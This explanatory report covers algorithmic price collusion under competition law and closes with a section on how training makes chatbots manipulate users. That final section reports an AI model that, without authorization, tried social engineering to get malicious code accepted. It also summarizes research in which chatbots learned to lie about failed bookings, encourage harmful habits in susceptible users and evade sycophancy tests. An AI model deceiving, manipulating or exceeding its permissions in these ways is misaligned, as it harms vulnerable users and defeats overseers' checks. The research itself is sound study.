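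The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2026. Sethi reads the ruling as treating rivals' subscriptions to the same service as only conscious parallelism. That reading is accurate only for the claim that remained, because the plaintiffs had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed with one another, and the judges therefore assumed they had not. The judges noted that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them, and they left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. They also said that rivals who agree to follow pricing recommendations are fixing prices even if the recommendations are optional.

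US agencies have argued for a broader reading of agreement. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), they argued that competitors can break the law without a direct agreement among themselves if they respond to a proposal for collective action by contracting with the same software provider. On this view, the invitation and the sign-ups together connect the competitors, forming the rim of the wheel. Because the appeal on this point was abandoned, the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide whether the hotels had formed an agreement this way.

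### RealPage and the use of confidential data

Data sharing was central to the government's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued the company in 2024, and in January 2025 the department also sued six of the country's biggest landlords, according to ProPublica. The main allegations, according to *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, were that RealPage used competing landlords' nonpublic data in its recommendations and discouraged landlords from setting rents independently. ProPublica also reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer says the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

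The Justice Department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, before any court had decided whether the company broke the law. Its main terms limit what the software can use and what landlords can learn from it:

- RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive information when the software determines rents, according to MLex's *RealPage settles with DOJ, agrees to stop sharing nonpublic pricing data* (2025).
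- It may train its models only on historical data at least 12 months old, and may not give subscribers rental data for any area smaller than a state, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).
- It accepts a monitor for three years, as Reuters reported in *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025).

The proposed settlement contained no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) invited public comments for 60 days, after which a federal court in North Carolina could approve the settlement if it found it in the public interest. A settlement sets no precedent, but this one shows the terms the department was prepared to accept from a supplier of pricing software.

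Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a sham and told Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" In law, that is true only if the landlords have agreed to follow the software. The economic worry behind it, that software using only public data can still keep prices high, is better founded. The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues were given only prices, which any online shop publishes, and still earned most of a monopolist's extra profit. Requiring old training data and banning private information would remove the contact between landlords, but might not bring rents down to the competitive level.

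### Programs that follow a predictable rule

In the predictable-agent scenario, each firm separately installs a program that reacts to rivals in ways those rivals can anticipate. It might match any price increase by rivals and cut prices whenever they do. A person has chosen the strategy, but the firms have communicated with each other only by posting prices.

The closest US case concerns Project Nessie, a program that Amazon began using in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Nessie predicted whether the online store with the lowest price for a product would follow if Amazon raised its own price. It alleges that Amazon raised prices where rivals were most likely to follow, and kept them up once a rival followed. Amazon allegedly turned Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, switching it off when customers and the media were paying more attention.

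The FTC did not claim that Amazon had an agreement with other stores. It relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and covers somewhat more conduct than the Sherman Act. Amazon replied that parallel pricing is lawful without an agreement. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let the claim proceed. Its *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) took its test from *Ethyl*, a 1984 appeals court decision. Where there is no agreement, *Ethyl* requires some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason.

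Intent is therefore much more important under section 5 than under section 1. A court can condemn a price-fixing agreement between rivals who have been in contact without asking about their motives, but when a firm has acted alone, the court looks for anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. The judge stated the requirement more narrowly than *Ethyl* does, mentioning only evidence of anticompetitive intent or purpose. Sethi concludes that a predictable agent is beyond the FTC Act unless such intent is shown. Under the full *Ethyl* test, the lack of a legitimate reason could also suffice, but a firm that buys software to set prices quickly and cheaply would have a plausible one to offer.

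The evidence of intent was fairly modest. The judge pointed to allegations that Amazon had learned from early experiments that competitors matched its higher prices, and had used this knowledge to choose which prices to raise. By that reasoning, a coffee-machine owner who receives a report that the rival follows every increase, and who keeps the program running for that reason, might be at some risk under section 5. An owner who never looks would be safer, which gives people who use programs they do not understand an awkward incentive not to check what those programs are doing.

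The same lawsuit describes a second Amazon program, which matched rivals' price changes to the penny, up or down, but never cut prices first. A senior executive predicted that "prices will go up". The FTC challenges the program, along with other alleged practices, under section 2 of the Sherman Act, and the judge let those claims proceed too. Section 2 requires no agreement, but it applies only to firms that use anticompetitive means and have monopoly power or are close to obtaining it, so it would not cover two ordinary online shops.

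At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Nessie did. A later decision by the same court, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025), dismissed claims about Nessie that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had brought under their consumer-protection statutes. According to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026), the FTC's case is due to be tried by a judge without a jury, starting on 29 March 2027. But Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to postpone the trial.

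In the predictable agent scenario, the prohibition in the UK's Competition Act applies if the firms' conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. It would be hard to apply to two shops that separately install a price-matching rule without telling each other.

### Programs that learn to coordinate

The coffee-machine case belongs to the last scenario. Each shop has its own program, which reads only public prices. No supplier has passed information between the shops, and no person wrote a rule that punishes price cuts. Most scholars presume that section 1 does not cover this conduct. Sethi notes that these arguments are still "anticipatory", because courts have not yet faced such a case. The Competition and Markets Authority's guide states the legal position for the other three scenarios but not this one.

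Gauci gives the example of three banks in a concentrated mortgage market, each with its own pricing engine. Within months, their rates settle in a narrow band well above the competitive level. In Gauci's view, the outcome resembles a cartel economically but is "almost nothing at all" legally. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission accepts that algorithms can help firms collude, but Gauci says the guidelines cover only cases with an agreement, a shared tool or a signal. The Italian authority examined airlines' pricing algorithms, which led to a discussion about transparency but no finding of infringement.

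### Powers that require no agreement

Under Part 4 of the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and impose remedies if it finds that competition is not working well. It does not have to prove that firms reached a common understanding, or decide whether any understanding was tacit or explicit. If the coffee-machine shops were part of a wider pattern, the authority could examine how all the sellers set prices, and then change the conditions that keep prices high. A market investigation could improve future prices, but it would not find that either owner had broken the law or give earlier customers their money back.

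The European Commission has nothing as strong, since its sector inquiries end only in a report, as Gauci points out. But it can enforce Article 102, which prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position. Usually one large firm is dominant, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, confirm that separate firms can be dominant together. They need no agreement or structural link, because collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone. The law firm White & Case's analysis, *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, notes that the Commission expanded the chapter on collective dominance in the final text.

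The Commission looks at four factors: whether the firms can reach a common view of how to coordinate, whether each can see if the others are keeping to it, whether there is a credible deterrent against deviating, and whether outside competitors or powerful customers could undermine the arrangement. It expects software to make some of this easier, because AI can make a market more transparent to the firms in it, and algorithms supplied by platforms or third parties may help quite different firms to coordinate. It also says that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

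The Commission does not require proof that any firm has threatened a rival or retaliated. The prospect of a return to normal competition can be enough to deter a price cut. The Q-learning programs that answered every forced price cut with a short price war would fit this description well. Programs without memory probably would not, because they cannot respond to a rival's cut. The Commission also refers to firms being "aware" that a cut would provoke others, and it is not obvious who has to be aware when only the programs monitor prices.

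A finding of collective dominance would not be enough to establish a breach, because holding a dominant position is lawful and only abusing it is prohibited. Abuse is an objective concept, and the Commission does not generally have to show that a firm intended to distort competition. This is a considerable advantage in cases of unintended harm, because the firms need not have made an agreement or wanted the result. But the abuse is hard to identify, because the guidelines deal with exclusionary abuse, in which dominant firms hinder their competitors, whereas the coffee-machine shops charge customers too much. Excessive pricing can also be an abuse, and the Commission considers its approach to dominance relevant there, but the guidelines contain no test for when a price is excessive. An authority that brought such a case would also face the old problem of finding a remedy, since it would have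 to tell the shops what price to charge or find some other way to restore competition.

In any case, the two shops may not be dominant. The Commission treats a combined market share above 50 percent as an indication of collective dominance, and many coffee machines are sold elsewhere. The Commission also acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, and its guidelines do not bind the EU courts.

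### A gap in doctrine or in evidence

Gauci thinks people often misunderstand algorithmic collusion as a crime that is hard to detect, and calls the gap "doctrinal, not evidential". Suppose an investigator obtained every record from both coffee-machine shops, including the code, the price history and the owners' emails. The emails, which might reveal an agreement in an ordinary cartel case, would here confirm that there was none. The investigator might be able to prove exactly how the programs kept prices high and still have no infringement of Article 101 to allege.

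Sethi denies that US law has such a gap, arguing that courts tolerate tacit collusion only because they cannot prove or remedy it without damaging ordinary competition. Where a program makes it possible to prove and remedy the collusion without that damage, the program's design, use or adoption can be the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement. The disagreement is over whether "agreement" means something that must pass between rivals or the coordination that courts can safely condemn. Better evidence about programs cannot supply the first, but it may be enough to establish the second.

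Gauci's account is closer to how courts now decide cases. The Ninth Circuit treated consciously parallel conduct as lawful without asking whether a court could have proved or remedied it, and *Wood Pulp* likewise requires more than parallel conduct. Sethi makes a serious argument for change, but a judge who adopted it would extend section 1 well beyond its present use.

Even if Gauci is right, an authority still has the practical difficulty of finding evidence of which scenario it is dealing with. Price records alone may not show whether a person wrote a program's rule or the program learned it, as in the study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. A written rule might reveal an anticompetitive purpose of the kind that section 5 of the FTC Act covers, while a learned one might reveal only that the owner wanted to make money.

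## Proposals to judge the pricing program instead of the minds behind it

If nobody agreed to keep the coffee machine's price high, an investigator will learn little from the two owners but may learn more from their programs. Several scholars have therefore proposed making a firm's liability depend on how its program sets prices. Legislators have been more cautious and have mostly regulated software that rivals share.

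### Prohibiting certain kinds of program

An early and detailed proposal comes from Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*. Harrington accepts that section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover programs that learn to collude by themselves, and argues for a new prohibition. The argument has four premises:

1. Collusion is a kind of conduct, and high prices are its result. Firms collude when they follow strategies that reward a rival for pricing high and punish it for pricing low. A strategy can affect a rival in this way even if nobody intends or understands it.
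2. Courts look for communication between rivals because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, and market data alone rarely settle what it was.
3. An investigator can observe a program's strategy, because the code determines the price.
4. The features that help programs to collude are different from the features that make them useful.

Harrington concludes that the law could ban certain pricing programs outright. An authority would prove a breach by reading the code, or by feeding market data into the program and recording the prices it sets. The authority would not need evidence of what the owners wanted, knew or said to each other.

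The second premise rests on the harm done by wrongly convicting firms of collusion. If courts treated parallel price changes as proof of collusion, a firm whose costs fell on the same day as a competitor's might delay its price cut to avoid looking coordinated, and customers would wait longer for it. Firms would also have less reason to avoid colluding, because a court might convict them even if they competed. Requiring evidence of communication reduces such mistakes, since competitors seldom have a good reason to discuss prices with each other.

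The third premise is safest for programs that follow a written rule. It also holds for simple Q-learning programs, because an investigator can reconstruct the whole strategy by looking up the highest entry in each row of the table. Reading the code of a large neural network reveals much less, so an investigator would have to test it. No one could test it under every possible market condition, and the program may have changed since the period under suspicion. Harrington replies that it may be enough to vary rivals' prices across a representative sample of conditions, and that a program's response to rivals may stay fairly stable while it adjusts in other ways. With language models, prices can also depend on small differences in wording, so an investigator would need the seller's exact instructions as well as the model.

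To support the fourth premise, Harrington lists what pricing software does for a competing firm. The software estimates demand, finds the best price for current conditions, adjusts quickly when they change, and can charge different customers different prices. None of this requires influencing what rivals will charge later. Some of it even hinders collusion, since random price experiments disturb coordination and rivals cannot easily monitor personalized prices. Quick adjustment fits the argument less well, because a shop that can respond to a change in demand within minutes can answer a rival's price cut just as fast, which helps keep high prices stable.

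### Choosing which programs to prohibit

Harrington suggests judging any proposed prohibition by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(program falls under the ban | it is collusive) / P(program falls under the ban | it is competitive)

A high ratio means that the ban catches a much larger share of collusive programs than of competitive ones. Suppose it catches 80 percent of collusive programs and 4 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 20. The share of banned programs that are competitive still depends on how common collusion is. If 50 of every 1,000 programs collude, the ban catches 40 of them and 38 of the 950 competitive ones, so nearly half of the banned programs are competitive. If 200 of every 1,000 collude, it catches 160 of them and 32 competitive ones, so one in six is competitive. Without data from real markets, nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

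Price matching, a rule that sets a firm's price or price change equal to a rival's, is one candidate for a ban. Firms could still charge identical prices if they arrived at them another way. Harrington points to documented collusion in petrol and supermarkets that relied on matching, and knows of no theory of competition that predicts matching. A competing firm might raise its price by 5 percent when a rival raises its own by 10 percent, but it would not normally copy the whole increase.

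Harrington's example of price matching shows how hard it is to choose what to ban. A shop that matches only its rival's price cuts gives customers a lower price at once, but the rival may then have less reason to cut. A ban on price matching would also have missed the programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which punished price cuts without matching them.

Harrington proposes three steps for finding better candidates. Researchers would first run learning programs in simulated markets until some pairs compete and others collude. They would then look for properties that only the colluding programs have. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden and check whether high prices become rarer while competitive prices stay as they were. Experiments since 2018 have made the most progress on the first step.

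The proposal also needs a legal basis. Harrington suggests section 5 of the FTC Act, which requires no agreement. But if other courts look for anticompetitive intent, as the court did in the Nessie case, an authority relying on section 5 would still have to investigate what people intended, and only a new statute would avoid that.

### Treating algorithmic collusion as a tacit agreement

Sethi, writing in July 2026, borrows much of Harrington's reasoning but thinks the Sherman Act already covers these programs. US courts sometimes infer an unlawful tacit agreement when rivals coordinate through an avoidable act that does nothing for customers. In 1974 John Foley, the head of a Maryland real estate agency, told competitors at a private dinner that he would raise his commission from 6 to 7 percent. Many of them soon did the same, and a court convicted them although nobody had promised anything.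 In the 1990s the Justice Department challenged airlines that used codes in a shared fare database to signal planned increases. The resulting order stopped most of these advance signals but left the airlines free to publish their fares.

Sethi argues that using a collusive pricing program is an avoidable act of the same kind, and proposes a different test and remedy for each scenario without an express agreement between people.

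| Scenario | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate programs with written rules | Experts read the code, looking for rules that tie the price to a rival's behaviour. | The court orders the firm to switch off or delete the program. |
| Separate programs that learn | Experts run a copy in a simulated market and see whether it rewards high prices and punishes cuts. | The firm limits the program's memory of rivals' prices, or adds a penalty for collusion to its objective. |
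| Rivals with a common supplier | Economists check whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms subscribe. | The court bars those firms from using the supplier. |

A firm that failed the test could still argue that its program had benefits, but it would lose if it could have achieved them without the collusive feature.

The code test can be hard to apply. Sethi gives "price = 0.998 × the rival's price" as an unambiguous example of a collusive rule, but this rule always undercuts the rival by 0.2 percent. If two shops both used it and took turns, a price of 100 would fall below 82 after a hundred changes. The rule could still keep prices high if the rival learned that cutting never wins customers for long. An expert who read that line could not tell whether prices would fall or stay high without knowing how the rival sets its prices. Firms that compete also take rivals' prices into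 account, so a test that condemned every program that does so would catch much ordinary competition.

The simulation test resembles the forced price cuts in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Those programs coordinated poorly with unfamiliar partners, so a copy tested with one might look harmless. An investigator would therefore want the programs of both shops.

The remedies for learned collusion also have gaps. Sethi would let a program respond to current or recent prices but not to a longer history. However, the programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to punish price cuts with only one period of memory, and even programs with no memory can reach high prices. Adding a penalty for collusion to a program's objective requires a reliable measure of collusion, and the program might learn to keep prices high in ways the measure misses.

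For shared suppliers, Sethi adopts a test that Harrington published in 2025. A supplier with few subscribers has little power to raise prices, because other firms would undercut its subscribers, but that power grows as more firms subscribe. Prices that rise with the number of subscribers therefore suggest that the supplier is coordinating them. An economist would compare prices with subscriber numbers over time, allowing for changes in costs and demand. Sethi cites a study of rental housing that found higher rents and lower occupancy where more landlords used pricing software, and an estimate by the White House Council of Economic Advisers that such software cost US renters $3.8 billion in 2023.

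Sethi's claim that only coordination can produce this pattern seems too strong. Suppose the software shows each landlord independently that the rent has been too low, and subscribers raise their rents. A landlord's most profitable rent usually goes up when competitors charge more, so each subscriber's most profitable rent rises further as others join. Rents would then increase with the number of subscribers even though the supplier had coordinated nobody. Finding this pattern is a good reason to investigate the supplier, but a court would need more evidence before treating it as proof of coordination.

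A broader objection is that the law should treat programs and people alike. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob" wherever it appears. If two shops may each employ Bob to watch the other's prices and respond, they may presumably use programs to do the same. Similarly, no court would ban binoculars because two petrol stations use them to read each other's signs.

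Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, whereas a pricing program also contains the rule for using it, and a court can examine and remove that rule. This is a good answer when somebody has written the rule down. A language model told to maximize profit is more like Bob, because it has no written pricing rule and its explanations may be unreliable. But unlike with Bob, an investigator can run a copy of the model hundreds of times under controlled conditions.

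Others object that the owners never intended to collude. Sethi replies that US courts use intent in competition cases mainly to help predict effects, and that firms pay for compliance training because they are already responsible for what their employees do. If firms were also responsible for their programs, they would have a reason to test them. This is a sound argument for holding firms responsible, but it does not establish that two programs have made an agreement when they have only read each other's prices.

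### Auditing prices for regret

An auditor can also examine the prices a seller charged, without inspecting the code. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes one such audit, which Hartline and several co-authors developed in 2024 and 2025. The audit relies on the seller's regret, calculated from the prices its rivals actually charged.

Suppose a coffee machine costs a shop 6 and the shop charges 8 for 100 days. It sells eight machines a day and earns 16. Against the same rival prices, it would have sold nineteen a day at a price of 7 and earned 19. If no other price would have done better, its regret per day is

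(1,900 − 1,600) / 100 = 3

A shop that was competing would have cut its price and earned the extra 3 a day. This shop may have held back because it expected its rival to retaliate. Holding back can maximize long-run profit, but it counts as regret because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. The programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues could therefore fail the audit, even though each was earning almost as much as it could against its rival's strategy.

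A regret rule also covers high prices that no threat sustains. Two programs that overcharge because they misjudge demand are not colluding under Harrington's definition, since neither rewards or punishes the other. An auditor applying a regret rule doesn't need to find out why a seller passed up a profitable price cut.

The calculation above compares the shop's earnings with those from one fixed price. Hartline prefers a stricter measure called swap regret. The auditor groups the days by the price the seller charged and calculates, for each group, whether another price would have earned more. Suppose the shop also trades for 100 busy days before Christmas, when it charges 9. Its daily profit on those days at each possible price would be as follows.

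| | Price 7 | Price 8 | Price 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days (the shop charged 8) | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Busy days (the shop charged 9) | 22 | 26 | 30 |

Over the 200 days the shop earned 1,600 + 3,000 = 4,600. The best fixed price, 8, would have earned only 4,200, so the simpler measure shows no regret. But if the shop had charged 7 whenever it charged 8, and kept its prices on the busy days the same, it would have earned 4,900. Its swap regret is therefore (4,900 − 4,600) / 200 = 1.5 a day. The simpler measure doesn't detect this because the shop's high earnings at Christmas offset what it lost on the other days.

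Hartline proposes that a seller counts as competing if its swap regret shrinks towards zero as the number of pricing decisions grows. Known learning algorithms are guaranteed to meet this standard whatever the seller's rivals do. Swap regret, the stricter measure, also protects against manipulation, because a rival can exploit some programs that avoid only the simpler kind of regret and lead them to prices that are worse for customers.

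The auditor doesn't need the source code but must estimate what other prices would have earned, so the seller must have tried them from time to time. Hartline reports a statistical test that, with high probability, passes a seller whose regret is below a chosen level and fails one whose regret is more than twice that level. Halving the chosen level quadruples the upper bound on the amount of data the test needs, as does halving how often the seller tries its least-used price. A small shop that rarely changes its prices might never produce enough data.

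The audit can also pass sellers that are not competing. An auditor who doesn't know a seller's costs has to allow for any cost that would make its prices reasonable. In the first example, if the machine had cost the shop 6.30 instead of 6, a price of 8 would have earned 13.60 a day and a price of 7 only 13.30, so the shop would have had no regret. Hartline reports that simulated Q-learning programs have passed the audit by settling on prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs. An authority could demand the shop's invoices, but the audit was designed to use only prices and sales.

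*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that some coordinated conduct in auctions passes audits of price levels and, under certain conditions, regret audits. Passing such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a seller is acting independently of its rivals.

The opposite mistake is to condemn a seller that is merely bad at pricing. Hartline accepts that a seller who charges a high price out of ignorance is not competing under this definition. Customers pay more than they need to, but it would be strange to fine a seller for failing to maximize profit. An order to use a better program would be more fitting.

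To avoid discouraging useful software, Hartline and colleagues suggest safe harbours, which would protect firms whose programs pass a statistical test. A firm would then know in advance how to stay within the law. But a safe harbour would also protect any collusive program that passes, so an authority should be able to withdraw the protection when other evidence of coordination appears.

### Laws on shared software

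Two US states passed laws in 2025 that are narrower than any of these proposals. California's AB 325 amends the state's main competition statute to cover common pricing algorithms, which are methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes claims easier to start, because claimants no longer have to set out facts that tend to rule out independent action. The claim against the Las Vegas hotels failed early for lack of such facts, and a similar claim might get further in California. The law doesn't cover two shops that each use their own program and have made no agreement.

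New York's law covers only rent-setting software. It applies to landlords who set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data, and to the firms that supply that software. It appears to cover those who act with reckless disregard as well as those who act knowingly. If so, a landlord who suspected that the software was coordinating rents and used it anyway could be liable without having spoken to another landlord, but one who never thought of the possibility would probably not be.

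Critics say such laws cover useful software. RealPage has sued over the New York law and, according to Sethi, argues in its complaint that the law could apply to setting prices with Microsoft Excel. Requiring recklessness would partly answer this objection, since a landlord who types a few advertised rents into a spreadsheet is hardly ignoring a known risk of coordination.

Hartline and colleagues object on more technical grounds that a rule against every exchange of information between programs, however indirect, would ban some programs that compete well. They prove that, in some markets, programs that keep their swap regret low inevitably generate information that is valuable to them, even if each program sees only its own results. The shop in the example did better by varying its price than it would have with any fixed price, so its choice of price reflected useful knowledge about the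 day. Learning programs can acquire such knowledge from each other's behaviour.

This is a strong argument against a blanket ban. It is weaker against the two state laws. Hartline and colleagues describe these laws as complete bans on algorithms, but both let a firm run its own pricing program on its own data. The proof also uses specially constructed games, which the researchers concede may not resemble typical markets.

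Sethi takes from Harrington's later work the further criticism that rules about data miss the main source of harm. One supplier could use pooled data to give each landlord better independent advice, while another could use only public data to raise the landlords' combined profit. The software's objective matters most. Sethi accepts that sharing data makes coordination easier, so limits on it may still help. But an authority that checked only the data could stop the first supplier and miss the second.

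### Liability for carelessness

Mexico may go further than either state. Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the country's competition authority, the CNA, was considering a negligence standard for price-fixing cases that involve a shared software platform. The supplier could be liable for failing to prevent collusion, even without proof that it intended any. The CNA's predecessor told the OECD in 2023 that responsibility is hard to assign when collusion emerges from self-learning systems, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). The CNA had only announced that it would consider the standard, so its details remain open.

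Under the ban that Harrington proposes, a firm whose program had a forbidden property would be liable however carefully it had checked. If the standard were negligence instead, a supplier could use the tests described above in its defense. It could show that it had run its program in simulated markets before release, watched whether prices rose as more customers joined, and kept customers' data apart. Courts would wrongly hold fewer careful firms liable, and suppliers would have less reason to withdraw useful products, but some customers would pay collusive prices for which nobody was liable.

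A settlement in Brazil gives some idea of what such precautions might look like. According to Baker McKenzie, the authority there investigated a supplier of pricing software to petrol stations but did not have enough evidence of an explicit agreement. In 2024 the supplier, without admitting tacit collusion, made a nominal payment and promised to separate its customers' pricing data more strictly.

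Singapore's competition authority has said that companies are responsible for foreseeable harm to competition from their algorithms, and the chairman of India's has said that businesses will answer for algorithms they profit from, whoever built them. By that reasoning, the coffee-machine owners might be expected to test their programs. But a thorough test would need both programs, and if the owners exchanged their pricing software to run it, they would be making the kind of contact between competitors that competition law discourages. The authority or an independent tester would have to run the test for them.

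## How training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for

The pricing programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues learned to punish price cuts because this raised their profits. A chatbot can learn to manipulate its users in much the same way if manipulation raises its reward. Scholars disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, so most experiments measure particular behaviours instead, such as lying to users or encouraging a harmful habit.

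### Four routes to manipulation

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Carroll and colleagues point out that some of that text is manipulative, and that the model learns to write that way. The model thus picks up manipulative techniques that later training can make more common, even though nothing at this stage rewards it for its effect on a reader.

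Training on human approval can also produce manipulation, as with the chatbot that learned to flatter lonely users. People rate replies by how good they seem, so training can reward a reply for flattering the reader or hiding a mistake as well as for being accurate and useful. One common result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in their human evaluators instead of giving better answers.

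Firms can also reward a system for what people do, such as watching, clicking or buying. A system that maximizes viewing time might steer people into a long video series, because many will keep watching to avoid feeling they have wasted the hours already spent. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a person's history whether they will like, share or comment on a video, and uses such predictions as the training reward. Such a reward depends on each person's tastes and could also depend on their weaknesses.

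A firm can also arrive at manipulation without training on approval or sales, by testing many versions of a product and keeping the most successful. Suppose a subscription service has a language model write twenty goodbye messages, shows each to a different group of customers, and keeps the one that persuades the most people to stay. If one message makes people feel guilty about leaving, it may well win, and the manager may see only a chart of how many customers stayed. If the next twenty messages are variations on the winner, the messages can make customers feel guiltier with each round.

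In all these cases the firm wants something from its users, but a system with an unrelated task may also manipulate a person who stands in its way. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports an incident from that summer involving a model attempting a cybersecurity challenge. Without authorization, the model used social engineering to try to get the person who maintained a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code.

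### Tracing an incentive to influence people

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to work out whether a system has an incentive to influence people. These diagrams have three kinds of node: the system's decisions, other important features of the situation, and the reward. Arrows run from causes to effects. If a path leads from a decision to the reward through some feature, the system has an incentive to control that feature. The system therefore has an incentive to influence users if such a path runs through their beliefs, moods, preferences or habits.

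Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts. Its reward today depends on the posts it chooses and on the user's present state. Today's posts also change the user, which affects what the system can earn tomorrow. The diagram therefore has two paths from today's decision to a reward:

- posts today → reward today
- posts today → user's state tomorrow → reward tomorrow

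Training the system only on today's reward gives it no incentive to change the user, because the second path then has no influence on training. If the developer instead trains it on the total reward over many days, the system has an incentive to make the user easier to please tomorrow. Longer horizons also allow more gradual methods, such as making someone addicted, which no system can do in a single step.

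Shortening the horizon would not protect a chatbot's users, because a reply can change what a person believes or feels before they rate it. Telling a customer that a failed booking has succeeded would be enough:

- reply → user's belief that the booking succeeded → thumbs-up

The test detects incentives to influence, which are not always incentives to manipulate. A tutor's clear explanation, for example, earns a thumbs-up by changing what the student understands. The test can also miss manipulation that comes from imitating text, because such manipulation doesn't depend on any reward from the user. Finally, somebody has to decide what to include in the diagram, which may be difficult where the line between a person's beliefs and preferences is unclear.

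Even so, a developer can draw the diagram before training begins, and a path through the user's state is a reason to look more closely. The developer may then be able to remove the path, for example by restricting what the system can do or penalizing changes in users. The developer can also train the system as though its outputs had no effect on the user's state.

### Why a small minority is enough

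Suppose a chatbot can answer a certain kind of question candidly or manipulatively. Most users slightly prefer candour, but 2 percent are susceptible to manipulation. The reward is the probability of a thumbs-up.

| | Candid reply | Manipulative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (98%) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Susceptible users (2%) | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The average approval for each way of behaving is:

- candid with everyone: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.694
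- manipulative with everyone: 0.98 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.656
- manipulative only with susceptible users: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.705

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, training would favour candour. Once it can tell users apart, training favours manipulating the susceptible ones. It doesn't need to identify them very accurately, either. Manipulating a susceptible user gains 0.55 and manipulating anyone else loses only 0.05, so if *p* is the probability that a user is susceptible, manipulation pays when

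0.55*p* > 0.05(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/12

When a chatbot estimates about a 9 percent chance that someone is susceptible, it therefore does better by manipulating them, even though most such people are not susceptible.

The company would see average approval rise from 69.4 to 70.5 percent, which looks like a small improvement. Reading a random sample of conversations might not reveal the cause. If the chatbot manipulates exactly the susceptible 2 percent of users, a sample of 100 conversations has about a 13 percent chance of including none of their conversations. The company's own test questions may reveal even less if they lack the cues the chatbot uses to identify susceptible users.

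### Learning from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced this kind of targeting. The researchers started with a small version of Llama, an open language model that had already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

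In one setting, simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but its booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to do this within a few rounds, and its replies became more extreme as training continued.

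At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent did. Short background descriptions suggested which users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and which were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the first group's harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to target the first group when the descriptions did not call them gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for it to tell them apart.

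Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about successful bookings to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to recognize as harmful. A company could take these precautions in good faith and end up with a chatbot that looked safer than it was.

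The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In it, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. An investigator looking for a purpose behind the manipulation could therefore find apparent concern for the user's welfare. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer.

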